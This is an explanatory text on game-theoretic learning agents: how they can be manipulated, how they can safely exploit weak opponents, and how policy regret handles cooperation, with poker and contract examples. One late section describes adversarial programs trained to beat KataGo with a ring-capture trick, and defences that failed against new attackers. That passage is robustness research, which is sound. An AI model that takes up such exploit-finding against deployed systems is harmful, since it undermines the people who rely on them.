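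One more step ensures that a fixed strategy can earn the optimizer as much as any scheme. The learners prepare a list of approximate equilibria and spend the first T^(2/3) rounds (465 when T is 10,000) watching how often the optimizer plays one particular action. From that frequency they infer which equilibrium it wants, and they play their part in it for as long as the optimizer keeps to the matching mixed strategy. The optimizer therefore gets the equilibrium it prefers from the list, which makes its behaviour predictable but may not suit the users.

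Computing an equilibrium can be impractical, and Collina and colleagues prove that no alternative avoids this difficulty in general. Any two-player game between learners can be extended by adding an optimizer whose moves don't affect them, but who can bet that one learner would gain by switching to a particular action. The bet pays that gain, which may be negative. In matching pennies, the first player wins if the two coins match and the second wins if they differ. If the first learner shows heads with probability 0.6 and the second tosses a fair coin, the second would gain 0.1 by always showing tails, so a bet on that switch earns 0.1.

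The optimizer sees the learners' probabilities before it bets, so it profits whenever they are not at a Nash equilibrium. A fixed bet earns nothing in the long run against learners with no regret. If the learners keep the optimizer from doing better than a fixed bet, they must be close to equilibrium in most rounds, and anyone could find an approximate equilibrium by running them and picking a round at random. Fast learning algorithms with this guarantee would therefore give fast randomized methods for PPAD, a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. The result applies even if the learners only need low external regret. It concerns algorithms that work in every game, so it doesn't conflict with Zhao's efficient method for auctions.

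### When another agent defects

A user can't force other users' agents to follow the scheme, and an agent that departs from it may break the joint guarantee. Collina and colleagues add a safeguard for the learners that keep following it. Each learner simulates how the others are supposed to play and compares the resulting payoffs with those it receives. It also plays at random in a small share of rounds, about 10% in a 10,000-round game, to estimate what its other actions would have earned. If the discrepancy grows too large, it switches permanently to a version of Blum and Mansour's method that needs only its own payoffs.

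The learner then has no swap regret in the long run, whatever the others do. It doesn't have to identify the defector, or even notice every departure, because small ones add little to its regret. If everyone complies, a false alarm is extremely unlikely.

The full scheme learns very slowly. With payoffs between −1 and 1, one term in its bound on swap regret is still 0.4 per round after 10,000 rounds and about 0.29 after a million. A user who doubts that competitors will adopt the scheme would do better to run an ordinary no-swap-regret algorithm from the start, which gives the same individual guarantee much sooner and doesn't require knowing anyone else's payoffs.

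## Is the agent that cannot be manipulated the best one for its user?

Low swap regret limits how much an optimizer can gain, but users care about their own payoffs. To compare algorithms by the user's payoff, suppose the user's agent commits to a learning algorithm and its opponent is an optimizer that knows which one. The agent knows the user's goals but not the opponent's, and an algorithm that serves the user well against one opponent may do badly against another.

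Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, therefore look for algorithms that no other algorithm beats across the board. One algorithm Pareto-dominates another if, in the long run, it earns the user at least as much against every possible opponent and strictly more against some. (If an opponent is indifferent between two plans, they assume it picks the one that is better for the user.)

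### What an algorithm lets the opponent choose

Long-run average payoffs depend only on how often each combination of actions occurs. An algorithm's menu is the set of all distributions of these frequencies that an opponent can bring about against it. The opponent picks the distribution that gives it the highest payoff, and the user gets the payoff that results.

In the coffee game, the menu of a no-swap-regret agent has four corners, and everything else on it is a mixture of them:

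| Seller's prices | Café's agent | User's payoff | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $60 | Always orders | 40 | 20 |
| $60 on a third of days, otherwise $90 | Always orders | 20 | 40 |
| $60 on a third of days, otherwise $90 | Always uses the catalogue | 20 | 0 |
| Always $90 | Always uses the catalogue | 20 | 0 |

A seller that wants profit picks the second row, which leaves the user with $20 a day. A hostile seller can't push the user any lower. A seller that only wants to sell as many crates as possible is indifferent between the first two rows, and the user gets $40.

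An agent that always uses the catalogue has a menu on which every record pays $20. Adding one record can improve this menu. Suppose the agent orders every day as long as the seller charges $60, and returns to the catalogue for good if the price goes up. No opponent can then leave the user with less than $20 a day in the long run, and a profit-seeking seller will charge $60 because it earns $20 a day instead of nothing. The user gets $40 a day, twice what the no-swap-regret agent gets from the same seller.

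A theorem of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues implies that no algorithm dominates this one. But this algorithm can have high regret. If the seller raises its price early on and then charges $60 forever, the agent stays with the catalogue and loses $20 a day compared with ordering.

Being undominated is a fairly weak requirement. The agent that orders every morning and never looks at its records also meets it, although a profit-seeking seller leaves its user with $10 a day. This agent does well against a seller who would rather lose the café's business but would charge $60 if the café kept ordering anyway.

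### One menu for all no-swap-regret agents

All no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu, as long as no action of the agent's is best only when tied with another. We can show this by grouping the rounds by the agent's action, as in the proof of the cap on the optimizer's payoff. With no swap regret, each action is a best response to the opponent's mix of actions in its group, so the record is a mixture of best responses. The opponent can also bring about any of these best responses by repeatedly playing the corresponding mixed strategy, adjusted slightly to break ties.

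Blum and Mansour's method and TreeSwap therefore give an opponent the same choices in the long run, even though they work differently and learn at different speeds. The second half of the argument assumes only low external regret, so every no-regret algorithm's menu contains the no-swap-regret menu, and some contain much more.

### Why the worst records matter

On any no-regret menu, the worst record for the user gives them exactly the security level, and several records may tie for worst. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that a no-regret menu with finitely many corners is undominated if and only if its worst records are the same as those on the no-swap-regret menu.

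Suppose a menu has an extra corner that gives the user only the security level, and the designer removes it. Opponents who preferred another record choose as before. Those who would have chosen the removed corner have to pick something else, which can't give the user less. At least one possible opponent's new choice gives the user more, so the smaller menu dominates the original.

The converse can be shown by plotting two different menus that have the same best and worst records for the user, with the user's payoff on the horizontal axis and some quantity on which the menus differ on the vertical axis. The upper edge of each plot is an arch, and in the simplest case the two arches share both endpoints. They rise by the same amount overall but aren't identical, so each must be steeper than the other somewhere. An opponent that values a weighted sum of the two quantities moves right along an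 arch until the slope falls to a level set by its weights. It gets further right on the arch that is steeper there, which gives the user a higher payoff. Each menu is therefore better for the user against some opponents, so neither dominates.

Rock-paper-scissors gives an example of a harmful extra record. Suppose both players throw rock in a third of rounds, both throw paper in another third, and both throw scissors in the rest. Every round is a draw, so the user averages 0, which is the security level. The agent could not have done better by throwing the same shape in every round. But it would have won the rock rounds by throwing paper instead, so the no-swap-regret menu excludes this record. If a no-regret menu with finitely many corners includes it, another menu dominates that one.

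### Contracts that exploit a learner

Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, study a client who pays for results and can change the terms each day. In their main example, a success is worth 1 to the client, who pays the user a share of it. The user's agent decides how hard to work:

| Effort | Cost to the user | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
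| Partial | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Full | 1/2 | 1 |

A share of 1/3 is just enough to make partial effort worthwhile, and 2/3 is just enough for full effort. Either share earns the client 1/3 a day, and no fixed share earns more.

Against a mean-based agent, the client can offer slightly more than 2/3 for the first 600 of 1,200 days and nothing after that. By day 600, full and partial effort each have a total of about 100. Full effort's total then falls by 1/2 a day and partial effort's by only 1/6, so the agent switches to partial effort and works unpaid until the end. The client averages 5/12 a day, and the user ends with nothing.

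Never working would also have earned nothing, so the agent has no external regret. But replacing partial effort with none would have raised its total by 100 points. The agent earns only its security level, and the record isn't on the no-swap-regret menu, which is the warning sign described above. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues use this game to prove that other algorithms dominate multiplicative weights (another name for exponential weights) and a large family of related methods. Their proof relies on showing that these algorithms' menus have finitely many corners, a condition they suspect is unnecessary. The dominating algorithm isn't always a no-swap-regret algorithm.

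### Contracts where both sides gain

In other contract games, the user is better off with a manipulable agent. Suppose that the client pays a share of the value of the work, and the choices are now:

| Effort | Cost to the user | Value to the client |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| Low | $2 | $10 |
| Medium | $3.20 | $13 |
| High | $24 | $39 |

The client's best fixed offer is just over 20%, which gets low effort. This leaves the client with about $8 a day and the user with almost nothing. Getting medium effort would take an offer of 40%, and high effort 80%, and either would leave the client with $7.80. Since the client can't do better than its best fixed offer against a no-swap-regret agent, that agent's user also gets almost nothing.

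If the agent is mean-based, the client does better by paying a share of just over 80% for the first half of the period and nothing for the second. The agent works at high effort while the pay lasts, then at medium effort for free. The client averages about $10.40 a day. The user makes about $7.20 a day in the first half and loses $3.20 a day in the second, for an average of about $2. A no-swap-regret agent would stop working soon after the pay stopped, so the client would have no reason to offer such a high share.

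Guruganesh and colleagues prove that both sides gain in a range of contract games, and that the gains can grow without limit as the number of actions increases. They also show that if the client can vary only the share it pays, its best plan is always to pay a fixed share and then nothing. However, the client has to know roughly how long the relationship will last. If it stops paying too early, the agent stops working before the end, and if it stops too late, it has paid for work it could have had for free. The advantage the client can count on shrinks as the length becomes more uncertain.

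So the user's payoff alone can't justify a non-manipulable agent. Collina and colleagues instead defend non-manipulability for its simplicity, which they compare to preferring simple auctions over complicated ones that might raise more revenue.

### When both sides run no-swap-regret agents

Brown and colleagues treat the choice of algorithm as a game and ask when two players would both be content with no-swap-regret agents. Either player could instead commit to a fixed strategy and get its Stackelberg value, but no more. So both are content only if the correlated equilibrium their agents reach gives each of them at least that much.

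In the coffee game it doesn't, because the seller ends up with nothing instead of almost $40 a day.

Brown and colleagues prove that in almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium (one in which nobody randomizes), at least one of the two players would gain by switching. "Almost every" means that the claim holds with probability 1 after small random changes to the payoffs. In almost every game, each player has exactly one Stackelberg outcome, and a correlated equilibrium can give a player its full Stackelberg value only if it consists entirely of that outcome. If neither player would gain by switching, their two Stackelberg outcomes must therefore be the same. The follower doesn't randomize in a Stackelberg outcome, and each player is the follower in the other's, so neither player randomizes in the shared outcome and it is a pure Nash equilibrium. Zero-sum games are an important exception,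 because a player gains nothing by committing in them.

Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, study algorithms that maximize the players' total payoff when each player sees only its own actions and payoffs. They prove that for every such algorithm there is a game in which some player gains by switching to a different algorithm.

Because an agent may struggle to find its Stackelberg strategy, Brown and colleagues also ask whether a user can gain just by accepting a weaker regret guarantee. They give this example, with the user choosing the row:

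| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 2 |

If neither player has swap regret, the user gets 0. The user's agent can keep playing Middle only against Left, because Bottom does better against Center and Top does better against Right. The opponent therefore drops Center, which is worth playing only against Middle. Without Center, Bottom is no better than Top against Left and worse against Right, so the agent stops playing Bottom against Right. Right then faces only Top, and Left gives the opponent more against Top, so the opponent always plays Left. The user then gets 0 whatever the agent plays.

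An agent with only low external regret can't do worse than that, and it can average 1. In one record where it does, a third of rounds are Top and Right, a third are Middle and Center, a sixth are Bottom and Center, and a sixth are Bottom and Right. Always playing Top, or always playing Bottom, would also have averaged 1. But both agents have to be designed to follow this record, with a fallback if the other departs from it. An agent using exponential weights wouldn't follow it, because Middle's total falls half a point behind every round and the agent would stop playing Middle. The user does even better if the agent commits to playing Top slightly less than two thirds of the time and Bottom otherwise. The opponent then does best to play Right, and the user averages almost 5/3.

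### Speed matters too

Ordinary learning agents can also earn less with the stronger guarantee simply because it makes them learn more slowly. In *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms*, Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2026) ran exponential weights against Blum and Mansour's no-swap-regret method in runs of 1,000 rounds, at the same learning rate. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the other player's bid, each item was worth 1 to both players. Exponential weights averaged 0.41 a round and the no-swap-regret method averaged 0.01. In Battle of the Sexes, where the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, the averages were 0.70 and 0.36. The faster learner settled on its preferred action first, and the slower one adapted to it.

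When Xu and colleagues raised the no-swap-regret agent's learning rate to compensate, the gap in Battle of the Sexes almost disappeared (0.53 and 0.55). In the auction it reversed, to 0.03 and 0.16. These experiments are therefore better evidence about learning rates than about the two kinds of regret. In some random games with seven actions per player, a difference of about 0.1 remained after the adjustment, but it favoured exponential weights in some games and the no-swap-regret agent in others.

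### When the user can guess the opponent's aims

The case for no swap regret is strongest when the user knows nothing about the opponent. For any algorithm with high swap regret, there is an opponent against whom every no-swap-regret algorithm earns the user strictly more. In 2025 Arunachaleswaran and colleagues extended this result to Bayesian and sequential games, using profile swap regret.

Often, though, the user has some idea of what the opponent wants. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, suppose that the agent has a list of possible opponents with a probability for each. They show how to find the no-regret algorithm with the highest expected payoff efficiently:

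1. Assign a record of play to each possible opponent.
2. Require that the agent has no regret in any of these records, and that each opponent likes its own record at least as much as the others and anything on the no-swap-regret menu.
3. Use linear programming to find the assignment that pays the user most on average.

The agent offers the opponent these records and switches to a no-swap-regret algorithm if the opponent departs from the one it chose.

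Without the no-regret requirement, the user may earn more, but the best algorithm is harder to find. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' method is efficient only if either the game or the list of opponents is small. But they have an efficient algorithm for the more cautious goal of maximizing what the user earns against the worst opponent on the list.

In the coffee game, the requirement costs the user half the possible payoff. Suppose the café knows the seller wants only profit. With two actions, every no-regret agent also has no swap regret, so all no-regret agents have the same menu. The seller picks the record on that menu that leaves the user $20 a day. The agent that orders only while the price stays at $60 gets the user $40 a day.

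## Can an agent profit from weak opponents without risking its floor?

The café's agent can earn $40 a day because it knows what the seller wants. In a zero-sum game, the agent always knows what its opponent wants, so it can earn more than its security level only if the opponent makes mistakes.

Suppose a player gains 1 point for winning a round of rock-paper-scissors and loses 1 for losing, and the opponent throws rock half the time and the other two shapes a quarter of the time each. Always throwing paper would earn an average of 0.25 points a round, or 2,500 points over 10,000 rounds. An agent that plays the equilibrium strategy would average zero. An agent that uses exponential weights has a total regret of at most 419 points, so it would win at least 2,081. Against a competent opponent, however, there is nothing to win, and the same bound allows the agent to lose up to 419 points. Müller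 and colleagues note that the possible winnings grow in proportion to the number of rounds T, while the possible loss grows only in proportion to √T.

Both kinds of agent can miss some weaknesses. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) considers an opponent whose throws are evenly balanced overall but predictable from round to round. If the opponent cycles through rock, paper and scissors, an agent that noticed the cycle could win every round. But repeating any single throw only breaks even, so an agent can have no regret without winning anything.

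### Risking only what the opponent has given away

An agent can compromise by playing safe until the opponent makes a mistake, then risking only what it gained from that mistake. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) proposes an allowance for risk that rises when the opponent plays badly. The method also adds a small amount to the allowance each round, so McCracken and Bowling could prove it safe only as the number of rounds approaches infinity.

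An agent can exploit an opponent without putting the value of the game at risk by risking only the "gifts" it has received, as Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm showed in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015). An opponent gives a gift when it plays a strategy that earns less than a best response would against one of the agent's equilibrium strategies. According to Jeary and Turrini's *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), this result disproved Ganzfried and Sandholm's own 2011 conjecture that no agent could exploit an opponent safely.

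Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every throw breaks even against the equilibrium strategy, including the hundredth rock in a row. If the agent starts to favour paper, the opponent can switch to scissors, and the agent's expected total falls below zero. Points the agent has already won by luck don't help, because the guarantee is about expected payoffs.

Now suppose the opponent sometimes runs out of time and forfeits a point. A forfeit is a gift, since any throw would have broken even. The agent keeps a bank, which starts at zero. After each round it adds what its mixed strategy would have earned on average against the opponent's actual move, minus the security level, which is zero here. It may then use any strategy whose worst expected payoff wouldn't overdraw the bank:

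| Round | Bank before | Agent's strategy | Opponent's move | Expected payoff | Bank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Equal mixture | Rock | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | Equal mixture | Forfeit | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | Always paper | Rock | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | Always paper | Scissors | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | Always paper | Scissors | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | Equal mixture | Scissors | 0 | 0 |

The opponent takes back only its gift and the agent's profit from round 3. If the opponent had kept throwing rock, the agent would have won a point in every round from the third onwards. With only half a point banked, the agent could have thrown paper two thirds of the time and rock and scissors a sixth of the time each, which loses at most half a point on average.

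In poker, one hand reveals only part of the opponent's strategy, so the agent assumes the rest was as damaging to it as possible. That way, it never counts a gain from a mistake the opponent may not have made.

The agent can also choose when to risk the gifts it has banked. Jeary and Turrini compared three rules in a six-card version of Kuhn poker, a simplified game in which each player gets one card and there is at most one bet to call. Against an opponent who acted at random for 1,000 hands, the equilibrium strategy won 0.14 times the opening stake per hand. Saving the gifts for the end of the match raised this to 0.17, and waiting until the bank could cover a full best response raised it to 0.20. Risking whatever was in the bank on every hand raised it to 0.27. None of these rules guarantees how much the agent will win.

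### Phased Aggression

Müller and colleagues provide both such a guarantee and a limit on losses. They adapt Phased Aggression, an algorithm that Eyal Even-Dar and colleagues published in 2008 for agents that see what every action would have earned. Their version needs only the result of the action the agent took.

Scale the game so that each round costs the user between 0 and 1. Let δ be the lowest probability that the safe strategy gives to any of the k actions, and let R = (1/δ)√(2T ln k). The algorithm then works as follows:

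1. Follow an exponential-weights learner with probability α and the safe strategy otherwise, starting with α = 1/R.
2. After each round, estimate the cost of every action from the observed one, as Exp3 does, and update the learner with these estimates.
3. If some fixed strategy has beaten the safe strategy by more than 2R since the current phase began, start a new phase. Double α and restart the learner.
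4. Once α reaches 1, use the learner alone for the remaining rounds.

The proof uses a more elaborate version of the bank. During a phase, the learner falls at most R behind any fixed strategy, including the safe one. In the first phase it controls only 1/R of the agent's play, so the agent loses at most 1. The phase ends only when some strategy is more than 2R ahead of the safe one. By then the learner must be at least R ahead of the safe strategy, so the agent has gained at least 1.

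The agent can lose at most 2ʲ⁻¹ in phase j, and it has gained at least 1 + 2 + … + 2ʲ⁻² = 2ʲ⁻¹ − 1 in the earlier phases. In expectation, it therefore never ends more than 1 unit behind the safe strategy, however long the game lasts. Its regret against the best fixed strategy is of order √T/δ, ignoring logarithmic factors.

In rock-paper-scissors, δ is 1/3 and one unit is 2 points, so the user risks 2 points instead of 419. However, the learner starts very slowly. Over 10,000 rounds, R is about 445. Against an opponent who always throws rock, the first phase lasts nearly 1,800 rounds, and the learner controls about one round in 445 during that phase. The algorithm's settings imply a total profit of only about 100 points out of a possible 10,000. Over a million rounds, the profit would be about 780,000 points out of a possible million.

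The safe strategy must give every action some probability, because otherwise the agent may never find out what the actions it leaves out earn. The café's safe strategy doesn't meet this requirement because it is a single action, the catalogue. If the agent can look up the seller's price every day, the 2008 algorithm still works, and the total amount at risk stays fixed however many days the café trades. If only customers see the price, every check may cost $10, and a fixed allowance pays for only a few checks. Tor Lattimore proved in 2015 that if an agent in this position keeps its total loss against one action constant, its regret against some other action must be proportional to T.

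Müller and colleagues suggest running the algorithm only on the actions that the safe strategy uses. The loss is still at most 1 unit, but the agent is then measured only against strategies made from those actions. For the café, the only such strategy is to use the catalogue.

They also prove that some of the regret caused by caution is unavoidable. For some safe strategies, any algorithm that loses at most a constant amount must have regret of at least the order of √(T/δ) when T is large. Their example has two actions, and the safe strategy uses the second with probability δ. The second action is either slightly better or slightly worse than the first. An agent that can lose only a fixed amount can't try the second action much more often than the safe strategy does, so it takes a long time to learn which action is better. With δ at 1%, the lower bound has a factor of 10 in front of √T, while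 the algorithm's guarantee has a factor of 100.

In experiments with 1,000 hands of three-card Kuhn poker, the algorithm didn't lose to the equilibrium strategy or to an ordinary no-regret learner, while the learner lost money to both the algorithm and the equilibrium strategy. Against an opponent who always bluffed with the lowest card, the equilibrium strategy gained nothing, while the algorithm started slowly and then won at close to the best possible rate. When the opponent played at random in 5% of hands and perfectly in the rest, the learner lost money over the whole run and the algorithm made a steady profit. The learner did better when the opponent played at random half the time, because it could use actions that the equilibrium strategy never takes.

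These results are less reassuring about the proven limit on losses than they look, because the experiments appear to have used a less cautious setting that the proof doesn't cover. With the value of R in the theorem, the first phase would last more than 1,000 hands.

The promise of profit also depends on the opponent not reacting. An adaptive opponent can play badly until the agent begins to exploit it, then switch to its equilibrium strategy. The agent still loses at most 1 unit, but it can no longer earn the profit that its regret seemed to imply. Müller and colleagues leave open how much an agent can be promised against such opponents.

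### Testing before exploiting

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, separate the question of whether an opponent is weak from the question of whether a response is safe. Their agent answers the first with statistics and the second by direct calculation. It begins with an equilibrium strategy and changes it only between hands:

1. It groups similar situations, such as holding a strong card while facing a bet, and counts how often the opponent takes each action in them.
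2. It puts a confidence interval around each frequency. The intervals remain valid however often the agent looks at them, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5% under the paper's statistical assumptions.
3. It treats an action as a weakness only if the whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. It then assumes the smallest deviation that the interval allows.
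4. It solves a modified game in which the opponent follows this model with probability p and plays freely otherwise.
5. It calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against the resulting strategy, and uses the strategy only if that amount is within a set budget. Otherwise it tries a lower p.

Step 4 builds on restricted Nash response. Ganzfried notes that this method amounts to choosing the most profitable strategy among those whose possible loss stays below some limit. Step 5 measures the finished strategy's loss without using the model, so a mistaken model can reduce the user's profit but can't make the loss exceed the budget.

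Li and Huang tested the agent in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, against 24 flawed opponents for 800 hands each. The budget was 0.15 chips a hand. The table gives average profits above the equilibrium payoff in the last fifth of the hands, and the most that a perfect opponent could have won per hand against any strategy the agent used:

| Agent | Profit per hand | Worst possible loss per hand |
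|---|---|---|
| Plays a full best response once it has confirmed a profit | 0.034 | No limit set |
| Plays a best response to the model half the time | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Li and Huang's agent | 0.209 | 0.15 |
| Knows the opponent's strategy from the start | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The second agent earns slightly more than Li and Huang's, but a perfect opponent could take almost 14 times the budget from it. Li and Huang also tested their agent against an opponent that played badly at first, then punished the agent once it began to exploit the mistakes. Their agent lost 0.009 chips a hand, compared with 1.25 without a budget. Across three games and 36,000 hands against hostile opponents, the agent's expected loss never exceeded the calculated limit by more than rounding error.

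The main limit on the agent's profit is how little data it gets. To confirm that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time rather than 10%, the agent needs about 1,000 observations of the relevant situations, and 800 hands provide only tens of them. Against 12 opponents whose mistakes were small and widely spread, the agent found something to exploit in 1 case after 800 hands, 5 after 2,400 and 7 after 5,000. In a larger version of the game, three opponents made blunders worth at least 1.3 chips a hand to a player who knew about them. The agent won nothing extra from these three in 800 hands because the situations that would have revealed the blunders came up too rarely.

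The floor is also weaker than the one from gifts or Phased Aggression. A budget of 0.15 chips a hand permits an expected loss of 120 chips over 800 hands, and the permitted loss grows with every hand. A user who would accept only a fixed total loss needs one of the other methods.

### Floors of approximate equilibria

All these methods start from a safe strategy, but in large games nobody can compute an exact one. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) measures safety relative to what a precomputed strategy guarantees. Every plan the agent uses, including those meant only to gather information, must guarantee nearly as much as that strategy, so the user's floor depends on how much the strategy guarantees.

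A strategy computed for a simplified game can guarantee much less in the full game than exact equilibrium play. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so programs typically solve a version that treats similar cards or bets as the same, then translate the solution back. Jeary and Turrini tested this approach on a version of Kuhn poker with four bet sizes. Exact equilibrium play limits the first player's expected loss to 0.056 a hand, which is the best possible guarantee. The expected loss could reach 0.118 with a strategy translated from the game with three bet sizes, and 0.297, more than five times the equilibrium loss, with one translated from the game with a single bet size.

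A "prime-safe" agent never does worse in expectation than its starting strategy's own worst case. Whenever an opponent fails to exploit its flaws fully, the agent does better than that worst case and can bank the difference to risk in later hands. The bank can grow even against a nearly perfect opponent, if that opponent doesn't target those flaws. Starting from the single-bet strategy, the agent that risked its whole bank every hand cut its average loss to such an opponent from 0.077 to 0.057. Against an opponent that played randomly for 100 hands and then perfectly for 900, it lost 0.155 a hand instead of 0.223. Despite these improvements, the agent's guarantee is still −0.297.

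Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* that the traditional safety standard is too strict, because strategies that don't try to exploit anyone are often exploitable themselves. That argument is reasonable for a designer deciding whether to add exploitation to an existing agent. But what the user can be promised then depends on the existing agent's worst case, which may be unknown in a large game.

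### Superhuman Go programs

Go has no hidden information, and its best programs play far better than any human. Their worst-case performance is still too hard to calculate, so the evidence about it comes from attempts to beat them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength.

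The attacking program was poor at Go, and human amateurs could beat it. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger KataGo didn't recognize until too late. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. Good results against ordinary opponents are therefore weak evidence that an agent has a high floor. An opponent who obtains a copy of the agent can practise against it in private until they find such a weakness.

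Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained programs on positions designed to show the trap, alternated between training new attackers and training the program to resist them, and replaced the usual neural network with a different design. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood new attackers trained against the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring.

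## Why does having no regret rule out cooperation in some games?

Poker and Go players have nothing to gain from cooperating, because one side's win is the other's loss. In most trade both sides can gain, and there a no-regret agent may miss much of what its user could have had. The clearest case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gets 0.6 a round if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.0 and the cooperator gets 0.

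Defecting earns 0.4 more than cooperating against a cooperator and 0.2 more against a defector. If the agent cooperates in a share s of rounds, its external regret is therefore at least 0.2s per round, so s must shrink to zero for an agent with no regret. Two such agents end up defecting in almost every round, and each user gets 0.2. Low swap regret has the same result because the game has only two actions.

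Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and each get 0.6 a round. Liu and colleagues point out that each still has an external regret of 0.4 a round, because always defecting against an opponent who always cooperated would have earned 1.0.

No player could actually have collected that 1.0, since a tit-for-tat opponent stops cooperating one round after the first defection. The calculation goes wrong by keeping the opponent's moves as they were. The next table compares three ways of playing against tit-for-tat over a long run:

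| Agent's play | Average payoff | External regret | Shortfall from always cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Alternates | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Always defects | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |

External regret ranks the three in exactly the wrong order, but it works well when the agent can't influence what it faces, such as when it forecasts the weather or buys a tiny share of a large market.

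### Policy regret

In 2012 Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed policy regret, which allows for the opponent's reactions. If uₜ gives the payoff in round t as a function of everything the agent has done so far, the policy regret over T rounds is the expected value of

maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a, …, a) − Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ).

The first sum is what the agent would have earned by playing a from the start, including the effect on the opponent.

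An agent can keep policy regret low if the opponent remembers only the agent's last m actions. The agent repeats each action for a block of rounds much longer than m. After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent reacts only to the current action, so the block's average payoff is roughly what that action would earn if the agent always played it. If the opponent's memory is unlimited, no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret.

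*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that an agent sometimes can't keep both policy regret and external regret low. So policy regret, unlike swap regret, isn't simply a stricter version of external regret. The proof uses a game that works like a loyalty scheme. Each round, the agent chooses Stay or Leave. If it chose Stay in both of the previous two rounds, Stay gives a reward of 1/2 and Leave gives 1. Otherwise, both give 0.

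An agent that always stays averages 1/2, and no other plan does better in the long run. Its external regret is also 1/2 a round, because Leave would have paid 1 every time. To have no external regret, the agent must leave on almost every occasion when leaving pays. It then has to stay for two unpaid rounds before it can earn anything again, so it averages at most 1/3, and its policy regret is at least 1/6. (The paper's informal sketch treats the two actions alike, and in that version the claim fails: an agent that plays each action twice in turn averages 1/2 with no regret of either kind. The formal proof uses the lopsided version.)

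Arora and colleagues also show that the conflict disappears when both players use stable no-regret algorithms. An algorithm is stable if the total change in its probabilities over all rounds, when the other player's last m moves before each round are changed, grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Exponential weights and Exp3 are both stable. External regret assumes that the opponent would have played the same way if the agent had moved differently, which is nearly true when the opponent barely reacts to the agent's recent moves.

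When two such learners play the Prisoner's Dilemma, low policy regret is a fair measure of how well the agent did. A no-regret opponent ends up defecting whatever the agent does, so the user could not have averaged more than 0.2 in the long run.

In other games, this version of policy regret can be misleading, because it covers only changes to the last m moves, and a slow learner takes more than m moves to react. In Shoham and colleagues' game with Up and Down, an agent that always plays Down has no policy regret, because playing Up would lose a point in each of the next few rounds. But if the agent had kept playing Up until the opponent adjusted, it would have earned 3 points a round from then on instead of 2.

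When all players keep policy regret low, their long-run play forms what Arora and colleagues call a policy equilibrium. Every coarse correlated equilibrium is a policy equilibrium, but the reverse isn't true. For example, two tit-for-tat players who cooperate throughout are in a policy equilibrium but not a coarse correlated one. Neither would gain by switching permanently to defection, because that player's payoff would fall to 0.2. Low policy regret therefore permits cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but doesn't ensure it, since two players who always defect also have low policy regret.

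### Comparing whole strategies

The 2018 definition compares the agent only with single actions. Liu and colleagues propose repeated policy regret, which compares the agent with complete strategies for responding to the history of play, such as tit-for-tat. These strategies can change slowly over time. The comparison keeps the opponent's strategy fixed but lets the opponent's moves change in response to the alternative strategy.

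By this measure, two tit-for-tat players have almost no regret. If one of them defects once, it gains 0.4 in that round, but the opponent defects in the next. If it goes straight back to cooperating, it earns 1.0 over the two rounds, instead of the 1.2 it would have earned by cooperating in both. If it waits longer to go back, it loses more. A player gains overall from defecting only in the last round, when the opponent can't respond. The regret is therefore 0.4 for the whole game, rather than 0.4 a round.

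Liu and colleagues prove that no agent can keep this regret low without some limits on how much the comparison strategies can remember and change. In a game where the agent guesses which side of a coin the opponent will show, an opponent who knows the agent's probabilities can make it wrong at least half the time. A comparison strategy that could change freely would be right every time, and one with perfect memory could do the same by counting the rounds.

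The opponent's memory must be limited too. Liu and colleagues add two opening moves to the opponent's side of a Prisoner's Dilemma. After one opening, the opponent copies the agent's first action, and after the other it does the opposite. It then repeats that move forever. If the opponent knows which first action the agent is more likely to take, it can choose the opening that leads to permanent defection at least half the time. With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 4 for a lone defector and 1 for mutual defection, the agent's expected payoff is at most 2.5 a round, while always playing one of the two actions would have earned at least 3. This opponent needs to remember only one round, because it can tell from its own last move what to play next.

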